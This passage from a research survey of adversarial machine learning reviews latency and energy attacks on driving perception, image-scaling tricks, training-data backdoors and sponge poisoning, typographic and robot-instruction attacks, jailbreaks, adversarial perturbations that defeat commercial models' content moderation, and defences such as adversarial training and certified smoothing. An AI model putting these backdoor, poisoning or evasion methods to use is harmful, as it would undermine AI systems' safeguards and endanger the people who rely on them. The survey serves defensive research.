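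The effect is larger in networks whose workload varies more. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) concerns spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses that each use energy. Gu and colleagues report that their attack multiplied the operations caused by these pulses by 1.5 to 2.6 but left at least 98% of the predictions unchanged, so checking only the labels would hardly reveal it. Attacks can also make vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, write more than necessary. In one experiment in the survey, altered pictures made four such models write about eight times as much on average, and the answers took between 2 and 24 times as long, depending on the model.

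### Why a late answer can cause a crash

A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres every second. If its software takes 2.5 seconds to process a picture, the car moves about 35 metres before it can react to a pedestrian in that picture, even if the software labels the pedestrian correctly.

Shorter delays can also affect a vehicle's estimate of its collision risk. In *LAVQA* (2025), a delay of 200 milliseconds during a right turn postponed the recognition of high risk by 0.75 seconds. With a delay of 300 milliseconds or more, the system did not recognise the high risk before the collision.

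A classifier like AlexNet does much the same arithmetic for every picture, so it is hard to slow down. A car's camera software is easier to slow down because it has to find an unknown number of objects. A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes and compares them with one another to remove duplicates, so doubling the number of boxes can quadruple the number of comparisons. In one attack that Gu and colleagues describe, a perturbation increased the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000. Processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, and the detector found 18% of the objects it had found before.

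An independent evaluation of four such attacks found that they did not transfer between versions or sizes of the detector YOLO. It also concluded that they could not make the removal of duplicate boxes take longer than limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds when that step ran on a graphics processor. Many detectors also limit the number of boxes they pass on, and *SlowPerception* (2024) gives this as a reason attacks on detection alone seldom lead to crashes.

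*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore attacks the next stage, the tracker, which links the boxes in each frame to objects from earlier frames. A tracker keeps a record of a lost object for a while in case it reappears, for example from behind a truck. The attack makes false objects appear in one part of the picture and then in another, and brings each back just before the tracker would delete it. A limit on boxes per frame doesn't stop this, because the false objects accumulate over many frames.

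On average, tracking took 454 times as long, but the whole camera system took only 28 times as long. Gu and colleagues explain the difference with a simple formula. If a stage normally accounts for a share f of the total time, and an attack makes that stage A times slower, then

$$\text{slowdown of the whole system}=1+f(A-1)$$

The two averages fit a tracker that normally takes about 6% of the total time. If such a system has to finish within twice its normal time, it misses its deadline only when the attack slows the tracker more than about 18-fold, so a tenfold slowdown does no harm. A large slowdown in one component is therefore weak evidence of danger unless the researchers also report how much time the system has to spare.

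Ma and colleagues tested the consequences in a driving simulator with Baidu's Apollo software. They report a crash rate of about 95% in their abstract but 70% in their introduction, both well above the 30% for earlier attacks on detection alone. The attacker needed the detector's parameters and control over the pixels of each frame, which is far more access than someone at the roadside has. In *SlowPerception*, Gu and colleagues describe an attack that instead uses a projector to create the false objects. They report an average processing delay of 2.5 seconds and collisions in 97% of simulated runs.

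Some experimental vehicles combine their own sensor data with data that nearby vehicles send them. One attack slowed processing by adding a perturbation to the data sent. On a test system with a real vehicle, each frame took more than 3 seconds to process.

A delay doesn't always cause a collision, because a car that detects late outputs might stop. But the attacker has then still forced the car to stop, possibly at a place they chose.

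### Inputs that break the arithmetic

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* mentions "not a number" errors, which can start when an intermediate result is too large for the computer to store and the computer records it as infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity then gives "not a number", and so does every later sum that includes the result. One such value in an early layer can therefore turn all of the classifier's final scores into "not a number".

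What the car does next depends on how the surrounding software is written. Computers treat both "greater than" and "less than" as false when one side is "not a number", so a program that brakes only when the risk is greater than 0.5 won't brake, while one that brakes unless the risk is less than 0.5 will.

Ordinary testing can miss these numerical errors. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) trained a digit classifier to 98% accuracy and confirmed that no MNIST image caused one. They then used fuzzing, a standard method for finding software faults. Their program changed inputs at random and kept those that produced a pattern of neuron outputs unlike any it had seen. It quickly found images that produced "not a number". However, they had deliberately written the loss badly to make such errors possible, and a classifier in use doesn't need to calculate a loss. The experiment doesn't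 show how common such faults are.

*Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (2025) adds that a numerical fault may produce an ordinary-looking wrong answer instead of an obvious error value. Such a fault may also occur without an attacker. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) studies networks that work on encrypted images and fail if an intermediate value leaves its expected range. Its search found realistic images that caused this failure. Digits from a different collection, which an honest user might submit, also caused it.

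An attacker can also exploit rounding errors. Many large models store numbers in a short format whose rounding error can reach about one part in 2,000. The error can therefore be roughly 0.001 for a value near 2, but 1 for a value near 2,000. In *Induced Numerical Instability*, Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026) changed pictures slightly to make the intermediate values in three vision-language models as large as possible. The models then did worse at describing pictures and answering questions about them. In one case, the answer to a question about what some walls were made of changed from tile, which was correct, to "glass".

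Wong and colleagues regard this as different from an adversarial perturbation because their search never uses the right answer. But the narrow definition concerns what a change does, regardless of how it was found, and the tile picture seems to meet every condition. The search also favours places where a small change to the input has a large effect on the output. This would happen even with perfect arithmetic, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from rounding.

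### Pictures that change before the network receives them

Photographs are usually larger than a network's input, so software shrinks them first. If it reduces a picture from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping one pixel from each 10 by 10 block, the network receives only 1% of the original pixels. An attacker who changes just those pixels controls the entire small picture while leaving 99% of the large one unchanged.

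*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) introduced this attack. *Decamouflage* (2020) illustrates it with a picture that looks like a sheep but turns into a wolf when software shrinks it. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that the default settings of some common image-processing systems are vulnerable. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), the attack works because the scaling methods don't give every pixel the same influence. Area scaling prevents it by averaging pixels, so the altered pixels in the example above would make up only 1% of each average.

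A network that answers "wolf" here is correct, because it received a picture of a wolf. Neither retraining it to resist small perturbations nor replacing it with a different network of the same input size would help. But the attack requires control over individual pixels, so it threatens a website that accepts uploads much more than a car whose camera films the street.

An attacker can also interfere one step earlier, when software decodes the compressed image file into pixels. A malformed file might declare a small picture but contain data for a large one. A faulty decoder may fail to reject the file and write past the end of the memory it reserved. This error, called a buffer overflow, can crash the program or let the attacker run their own code. The classifier may then never run, and the attacker's code may supply the answer that the rest of the system receives.

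In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) list software exploits such as buffer overflows separately from perturbations. In their view, someone who submits a perturbed picture uses the system as any other user does, whereas someone who exploits a buffer overflow breaks the traditional rules of access.

Whether a malformed file is in the adversarial domain depends on where engineers draw the boundary of the model. A file that crashes the decoder is an input if the boundary encloses the whole computation, including the decoder, but not if the model accepts only the decoded grid of numbers. The wider boundary fits better with the 2019 definition, which also covers general cyber-attacks. Engineers who choose the narrower boundary have to cover the decoder elsewhere in the assurance case.

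### Triggers planted in the training data

Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small yellow flower on them to a training set and labels them "speed limit". A network trained on this set learns to recognise ordinary stop signs but to output "speed limit" when the flower appears. This planted behaviour is a backdoor, and the flower is its trigger. Tests on untampered photographs won't reveal the backdoor, because none of them shows the flower. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* says that detecting hidden backdoors is, in general, an open challenge.

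Inspecting the training pictures may not help either. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) combines backdoors with the shrinking attack, so the full-size files look normal and the tampering appears only after the software resizes them.

A stop sign with a flower meets the definition of the adversarial domain because an attacker can put the flower there and let the camera record it. It usually isn't a small-perturbation example. The flower is plainly visible, and it changes some pixels far more than the usual limits allow. The attacker also works in the opposite order from Szegedy and colleagues, first picking the mark and then shaping the network to respond to it, so even a very ordinary object will do. (An attacker could choose a faint pattern as the trigger instead, and the result might then meet the narrow definition as well.)

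Some backdoors make a model write too much rather than choose a wrong label. Gu and colleagues describe one in vision-language models that plan a car's driving. When a natural-looking reflection appears in the camera image, the model writes an abnormally long answer, which delays the plan. Another attack tampered with less than 1% of a language model's training data. The trigger then made the model write without end in every test, even after later safety training.

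*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that needs no trigger. The attacker tampers with training so that the network uses more energy on every input, up to 1.57 times as much in simulations of specialised chips. The attacker then doesn't need to submit any adversarial inputs, because any user's photograph makes the network use extra energy.

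### Words that a model reads in the scene

In 2021 Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label marked "iPod" on an apple, and the network CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP learned by matching pictures from the internet with their captions. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, so reading those words helps with the matching. The network came to respond similarly to a picture of a thing and to its written name, and in this case the written name affected the classification more than the apple did.

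The result is still a wrong label, but the attacker needs only a pen, and the change is plainly visible. People read the word too, but they understand that sticking it on an apple doesn't turn the apple into a music player.

The problem is more serious when a model follows instructions as well as naming objects. A vision-language model receives a picture and its user's request together and may treat words in the picture as part of the request. Text alone can cause a similar problem. In one experiment in the survey by Gu and colleagues, attackers hid irrelevant puzzles in public documents that an application's language model would consult. The model worked through the puzzles, doing up to 46 times as much reasoning, and still answered the user's question correctly.

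Some newer models turn camera pictures and instructions directly into a robot's movements. Gu and colleagues review several attacks on them from 2025 and 2026:

- Short phrases that sounded like safety warnings, played into a robot's audio channel, made it stop in up to 98.3% of attempts.
- A single altered image made three models ignore later instructions and stay still, with an average success rate of 76.2%.
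- A patch in the camera's view disrupted the connection between what a model saw and what its instructions said, so the robot repeated wrong actions until its task failed.
- Perturbations of individual video frames caused safety violations in more than half of attempts, and the researchers confirmed the effect on a physical robot.

It can be hard to say what the right response to a false warning would have been. A robot should stop when somebody shouts that a child is in the way, and training it to ignore such warnings would make it more dangerous. Only the first of these attacks works through the meaning of words, and it uses sound, so the results don't show how often a robot would obey a written note held up to its camera.

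### How the cases fit the five conditions

The narrow definition requires a correctly classified original, a small change, an unchanged true label, a different answer and a deliberate choice. None of these conditions concerns time, energy or movement. The attack on trackers arguably meets all five, but counting wrong labels would not measure the delay that causes the crash.

| Case | Conditions it breaks |
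|---|---|
| Sponge input that leaves the answer unchanged | Different answer. Also original and small change, if the attacker builds it from nothing |
| Slight change that floods a tracker with false objects | None, if false objects count as a different answer |
| Input that produces "not a number" | Different answer, if the software returns no label |
| Honest user's digit that overflows an encrypted network | Small change and deliberate choice, since nobody altered the digit |
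| Slight change that enlarges rounding errors and alters the answer | None |
| Sheep that shrinks to a wolf, compared as full-size files | Small change, if the limit applies to each pixel |
| Sheep that shrinks to a wolf, compared at the network's input | Small change and unchanged true label |
| Malformed file that crashes the decoder | Small change, unchanged true label and different answer, since no picture reaches the network |
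| Stop sign with a visible trigger | Small change |
| Apple with an "iPod" label | Small change |
| False spoken warning that stops a robot | All except deliberate choice, since the robot isn't labelling anything |

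## What robustness measurements and defences establish

Robust accuracy, the standard measure of a classifier's robustness, is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit, such as 8 brightness levels per colour value. It counts only wrong labels, so delayed answers and crashed decoders don't affect it. An engineer would rather know the share of test images that no permitted perturbation can make the classifier mislabel, which lies between the share proved robust and the robust accuracy measured by attack.

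### Two bounds on 100 images

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, and an attack finds permitted perturbations that make it mislabel 30 of those 90. The share of photographs it labels correctly under every permitted perturbation is then at most 60%. The share may be lower, because the attack may have missed perturbations that would work on some of the other 60. If a proof then establishes that no permitted perturbation can make the classifier mislabel 45 of those 60, the share is at least 45%. For the remaining 15, nobody has found a perturbation that works or ruled one out.

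A second attack can be useful even if it is weaker overall. If it succeeds on only 25 photographs but the first attack missed 8 of them, the upper bound falls to 52%. This is why AutoAttack, the usual test, combines four attacks (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). A better proof could likewise raise the lower bound. Both bounds apply only to these photographs and this limit.

### Training on the worst perturbations found

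Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising the loss that remains after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\min_\theta\;\text{average over }(x,y)\text{ of}\;\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\text{loss}(\theta,\,x+r,\,y)\Big]$$

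The maximisation inside the brackets is an attack, and the minimisation outside them is training. The program alternates between the two:

1. It takes some training images and moves each to a random point within the limit.
2. It takes several gradient steps that raise the loss. After each step, it brings any value that has gone past the limit back to the limit.
3. It adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels.

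The second step is projected gradient descent, a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. Danskin's theorem justifies the third step. It shows that if the program has found the worst perturbation, adjusting the parameters against that perturbation alone lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold for real networks, but the loss on the altered images fell steadily in the experiments.

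If the program could solve the inner maximisation exactly, a loss close enough to zero would prove that no permitted perturbation fools the classifier on the training images. But gradient steps only approximate the maximum. To see how closely, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so the researchers conjectured that other gradient attacks would do little better. This is good evidence about gradient attacks, but it doesn't prove that no stronger perturbation exists.

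Their results also show how much measured robust accuracy depends on the effort put into the attack. The digit classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel scored 95.6% against one gradient step, 93.2% against 40 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 random restarts. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes limited to 8 brightness levels, the score fell from 56.1% against one step to 45.8% against 20.

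The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its training also took far more computation, because the program ran seven attack steps before each adjustment of the parameters. Training against the one-step attack took less computation but failed at this limit. The network learned to handle only the narrow set of perturbations that attack produces and had no resistance to the repeated version. Small networks trained against the stronger attack learned nothing useful and gave every image the same label.

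### Why so many published defences failed

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences from papers accepted at the ICLR conference that year, all claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, but the perturbations that fool the network still existed.

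One defence, for example, rounds pixel values before classifying the image. A graph of rounded values looks like a staircase, which is flat almost everywhere, so an attack that follows the slope gets stuck. But rounding hardly changes the picture, so the attacker can run the defence as designed and calculate the gradient as though the rounding step weren't there. Against defences that changed the picture at random, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random changes, as the designers of the printed turtle had done with camera angles.

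These attacks cut the accuracy of six defences that hid the gradient to between 0% and 9%, within the limits that the original papers had set on the attacker. A seventh fell to 55%. Two other defences didn't hide the gradient. One of them, adversarial training, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

Some warning signs can reveal such defences. An attack with many gradient steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who relies on transfer. An attack with no size limit should always succeed. If an attacker can change every pixel by more than half of the brightness range, they can turn every picture the same grey. Mądry and colleagues point out that an earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban nevertheless reported 70% accuracy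 at a limit of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this unreliable figure to testing only with the one-step method.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), however, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences from leading conferences, although their developers had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that such testing cannot be automated.

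RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks defences using an automated test called AutoAttack. It tries to exclude designs that only block gradient attacks, but a score may still be too high if a defence has a weakness that AutoAttack doesn't cover. One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a better attack may exist however many have failed.

### A guarantee from random noise

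A proof avoids this problem, but proofs about large networks are hard to obtain. The Lipschitz bounds for AlexNet guaranteed almost nothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made proofs easier to obtain by changing how the classifier chooses a label. Their program makes many copies of a photograph, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and runs the network on all of them. The "smoothed" classifier returns the most common label.

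Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below R can change the smoothed classifier's answer, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations from its middle. If σ is 0.25, and 97.7% of noisy copies get one label and 2.3% get another, Φ⁻¹ gives 2 and −2, so R is 0.5.

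The proof considers the worst possible network. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by its own length, and it does the most damage if the network's boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. If 97.7% of the copies are on one side, such a boundary is two standard deviations, or 0.5, from the centre of the cloud, so any shorter shift leaves more than half of the copies on the original side. Every other network with the same percentages is at least as safe, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of how the network works.

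Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of the image. Certifying an ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on one graphics processor, and each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program gave no answer for 12% of photographs.

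| Noise σ | Guaranteed Euclidean length | Correct without attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 57% | 19% |
| 1 | 3 | 44% | 12% |

More noise extends the guarantee but hides details the network needs. For comparison, the undefended Inception-v3 network that Athalye and colleagues used classified 78.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

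The guaranteed lengths are also very short. Changing each of the 150,528 values by one brightness level gives a perturbation with a length of about 1.5, three times the limit in the first row. The perturbations in the ostrich experiment had a length of about 2.5, so the guarantee would cover them for between 12% and 19% of photographs.

*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable where security is critical, because even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high, and that thousands of runs per image take too much computation. It instead develops networks with over a billion parameters whose Lipschitz bounds give guarantees that don't depend on chance. The objection about computation is stronger, since a 0.1% risk seems minor when 51% of photographs have no valid certificate for a correct answer even at the shortest length.

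### The best scores on standard tests

In July 2026, Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with undefended ones. The most robust model in each category was a version of MeanSparse, a 2024 method by Amini and colleagues. In the table, "levels" means the largest change to any colour value, out of 255.

| Photographs | Limit | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model | Best undefended model |
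|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The first row is a large improvement on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured in 2017, especially since AutoAttack is a tougher test than theirs. But an attacker can still make the best model mislabel a quarter of these small photographs. CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, is much harder. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting models, so the best listed scores may not be the best achievable.

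Papers on defences usually report the defended model's accuracy with and without an attack, but not the accuracy of an undefended model. Bunzel argues that this hides how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust. The top defended ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate on ordinary photographs than the best undefended one, though part of that gap reflects differences in design. Robust ImageNet models are on average 8.5 points less accurate than undefended models of the same architecture. For CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, the average gap is 7.9 points among models with an exact undefended match.

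### Commercial models and perturbations made elsewhere

Adversarial examples also transfer to commercial vision-language models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed perturbations using only publicly available versions of CLIP, the network that labelled an apple "iPod". Each perturbation was meant to make a model mistake one photograph for another, chosen at random. The researchers then tested the altered photographs on commercial models.

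| Model | Success with up to 16 levels | Success with up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 52% |
| Claude 4.6 | 81.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 80.9% | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85.7% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 83.2% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.7% | 25% |
| GLM-4.6V | 84.7% | not given |
| Step 3.7 | 70.6% | not given |
| MiniMax M3 | 64.6% | not given |
| MiMo V2.5 | 62.3% | not given |
| Average | 77.1% | 47.7% |

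An attack counted as successful if a language model judged the target model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the intended one to be similar enough. This criterion is loose, but a test using questions with known answers supports the result. Six commercial models averaged 60.7% accuracy on questions about the original photographs and 16.1% on questions about the altered versions.

The results at 8 levels are more convincing, because changes of 16 levels can add a faint but recognisable picture. In one case, a cat came to resemble a print on a shower curtain. Nie and colleagues also found outlines of the intended objects in their perturbations. At 8 levels, the standard limit for CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded about half the time.

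Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning, presumably because the model was reasoning about a picture it had already misread. The attack also affected content moderation, where an uploader controls every pixel. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it, while Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

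*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that such pictures also work in the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one example, the models described a panda as a dog. The examples are selected, so they show that the attack can work, but not how often.

A model that resists one attack may not resist another. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but in one comparison only 17% against Claude 3.5. Nie and colleagues found that the same method, M-Attack, succeeded only 29.1% of the time against the newer GPT-5.4, compared with 77.2% for their own method. Testing GPT-5.4 only with M-Attack would have greatly overestimated its robustness. Likewise, if an older method fails against a model released since these tests, that doesn't show how vulnerable the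 model is to such attacks.

Publishing defended models may help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 architectures and found that perturbations designed on adversarially trained models transferred significantly better than those designed on ordinary ones. Similarly, in the 2017 figures for Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 86.0% against perturbations made on an ordinary copy and 64.2% against those made on a second defended copy.

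### Success that is hard to define

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that even small perturbations remain largely unsolved after a decade of research, and that the problems researchers now study in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their clearest example is the jailbreak, a text that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. A program can judge whether the school bus attack succeeded, but "harmful" has no formal definition by which to judge a jailbreak. It also makes no sense to limit how much an attacker can change the input, because the model should never produce harmful content, whatever the input.

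Attacks are also harder to search for in text than in images, because text consists of separate words, which makes gradients much less useful. People still find better jailbreaks by hand than programs do, so an automated test may miss the worst attacks, and its upper bound on robustness may be far too high. Lower bounds cannot be proved, because a proof would need a definition of the outcome the model must avoid, and no one has given one.

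Evaluations often use another language model as the judge, and that model makes mistakes and may be open to attack. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test. Both problems affect results on commercial multimodal models, although attacks on these models have an exact limit on how much the input can change.

The claim in the published version's title that the field is "Not Making Any Progress" is too strong for work on images, where robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by nearly 30 points since 2017. Researchers could measure that improvement only because the task stayed the same and had a definite right answer. Rando and colleagues are right that most work on language models has neither advantage.

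### Distortions that the training didn't include

Robust accuracy measured against pixel changes of up to 8 levels doesn't establish how a classifier performs at 9 levels, or when an attacker warps the picture instead of changing its colours. Mądry and colleagues found that their digit classifier's accuracy dropped sharply just past the limit of 0.3 used in training. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) examined robustness to kinds of attack not anticipated in training, and the accompanying paper describes the experiments.

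In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues trained 48 networks against various attacks, using 100 of the ImageNet classes. They tested each network on six kinds of attack that they meant defenders to leave out of training. One warps the picture, and another alters its compressed JPEG data. Three others add fog, snow or striped noise, with a program choosing the most damaging pattern. The sixth limits the sum of all the changes rather than the largest change.

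These attacks aren't equally difficult, so the researchers compared each network with the best that training on the same attack could achieve:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{sum of the network's accuracies at six attack sizes}}{\text{sum of the best accuracies after training on that attack}}$$

A score near 100 means a network does about as well against an unfamiliar attack as a network trained to withstand that attack. The table shows networks trained against changes of up to a given number of brightness levels per value.

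| Training limit | Ordinary accuracy | Score against the same kind of attack | Average score against the six other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 levels | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Mild adversarial training tripled the average score against unfamiliar attacks to 42.3, but this was still less than half of what training on each attack would have achieved. Increasing the limit from 4 to 32 levels improved the score against the familiar attack but lowered the average for the others by a quarter. Ordinary accuracy fell by about a sixth, which explains only part of that drop. A developer who looked only at the familiar attack would have chosen one of the networks that do worse against the others.

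The harm is relative to milder training, since even the network trained at 32 levels had more than twice the average score of the undefended one. The result also depends on the norm, as training against perturbations with a limited Euclidean length did better, with a top average of 50.7. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) similarly found that training against warped pictures transferred poorly to some other attacks and sometimes made networks more vulnerable to them.

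*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that withstanding small changes to every input value can conflict unavoidably with withstanding shifts of the picture, at least in a simple artificial task. Each input has one strong clue to its class in a known position and many weak clues elsewhere. Small changes to every value can overwhelm the weak clues, so a classifier must rely on the strong one to withstand them. But an attacker who can shift the picture by up to 3 pixels in each direction can move the strong clue to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier can withstand shifts by ignoring those positions and using only the weak clues, but it is then vulnerable to small changes again. The proof doesn't show that the same conflict is unavoidable for photographs.

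Researchers are still looking for training methods that generalise further. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains networks against one norm and tests them against three, as well as against common kinds of image damage, to learn which design choices help with unfamiliar perturbations. It acknowledges that these tests still differ from real-world conditions. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews attempts to improve robustness by training on several attacks at once, changing the loss, enlarging the network or combining several networks, and concludes that the gains have been limited so far.

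## Arguing that a system is safe when an adversary chooses the inputs

Engineers who know a classifier's robust accuracy still have to argue that the system containing it is safe to use. For failures that happen by chance, they can usually test the system on inputs like those it will receive in use and, if few cause failures, infer that failures in use will be rare. This statistical argument fails when an adversary chooses the inputs, and no substitute for it supports as strong a conclusion.

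### Three million tests without a failure

A trained model that has stopped learning normally gives the same answer to the same input every time. Its failure rate therefore depends on which inputs arrive. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* defines the probability of failure as

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,P(x)$$

where P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and the other factor is 1 if the model answers x wrongly and 0 if it doesn't. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use much the same measure. They call the description of how often different inputs occur the operational profile.

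Suppose engineers draw 3 million test inputs at random from that profile and the model gets them all right. If its true failure rate were one in a million, the chance of such a clean result would be

$$(1-0.000001)^{3{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{-3}\approx 0.05$$

At any higher failure rate, the chance would be smaller. The engineers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most one in a million. In general, to claim a rate of at most one in N at that confidence, they need about 3N tests with no failures. If they allow for one failure, they need about 4.7 million tests to make the same one-in-a-million claim.

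*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* applies this kind of reasoning to a system that warns pilots on the ground when they approach a No Entry sign. The safety target allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. A network examines 12 camera images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of 7 or more misses is

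$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,0.1^{\,i}\,0.9^{\,12-i}\approx 0.00005$$

The system would miss about one sign in 20,000, well within the target, even though the network gets one image in ten wrong. The developers would need 26,393 independent images from a representative sample to measure the network's miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error.

### The premises an adversary removes

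The calculation assumes that the test inputs are representative of the inputs in use. An adversary can make them unrepresentative by changing the input distribution, P(x). A model can pass three million tests and still fail on one input in a million. An attacker with a copy of the model who tries 1,000 random inputs a second would find a failure after about 17 minutes on average, and could then submit that input every time. A gradient search might find a failure in a few steps.

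Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained a network to tell two spheres apart. It made no errors on 20 million random points, which supports a failure rate below about one in 7 million, yet a gradient attack found errors close to typical points. The bound was correct for random points, but it didn't limit what a search could find.

An adversary can also break the assumption that misses are independent. A sticker that hides a No Entry sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. If it works in all 12 images, the system is certain to miss the sign, even though the network's measured miss rate is still 10%. A weaker sticker that raised the miss rate to 60% per image would make the system miss the sign about two times in three, even if the misses remained independent. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* assumes that the software preparing the images adds no adversarial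 transformations, but a sticker would alter the scene before that software runs.

### Estimating how often attacks will occur

Developers can keep the statistical argument by including attacks in the operational profile. In *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020) propose that developers describe the situations a model will face, weight each by its likelihood and add up the expected damage. Their example is a car in a city with regular fog and rain, where there is a 0.1% chance that somebody has altered a street sign to fool the model.

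Let p be the failure rate without an attack, q the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, and s the share of attacks that succeed. The overall failure rate is then

$$(1-q)\,p+q\,s$$

If p is one in a million, q is 0.1% and s is 50%, the overall rate is about one in 2,000, roughly 500 times the rate without attacks. Nearly all of the overall rate comes from q and s, and 3 million ordinary tests provide no information about either.

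Engineers can use weather records to estimate how often fog occurs, and that frequency doesn't depend on how well a car handles fog. Attackers, however, respond to how well an attack works. If somebody publishes a sticker that fools a popular car, q may rise within days. If the manufacturer fixes that weakness, attackers may switch to another. A record with no attacks may only mean that nobody has yet had a reason to try.

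The method is more useful without the frequency weights. Schwerdtner and colleagues store the results for each kind of damage and attack separately, so an engineer can see how a model performs under a particular attack without relying on an estimate of how often it occurs.

Dong and colleagues argue that a model can rarely withstand every perturbation of every input, and that every practical application has an acceptable level of risk. They therefore estimate the proportion of inputs in each small region that the model gets wrong, and weight the regions by how often inputs fall in them. This is the right measure for random noise, but it can badly underestimate the danger from an attacker. A region in which one input in a billion fails counts as almost perfectly reliable, yet a gradient search may find that input quickly.

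### Known attacks, proofs and red teams

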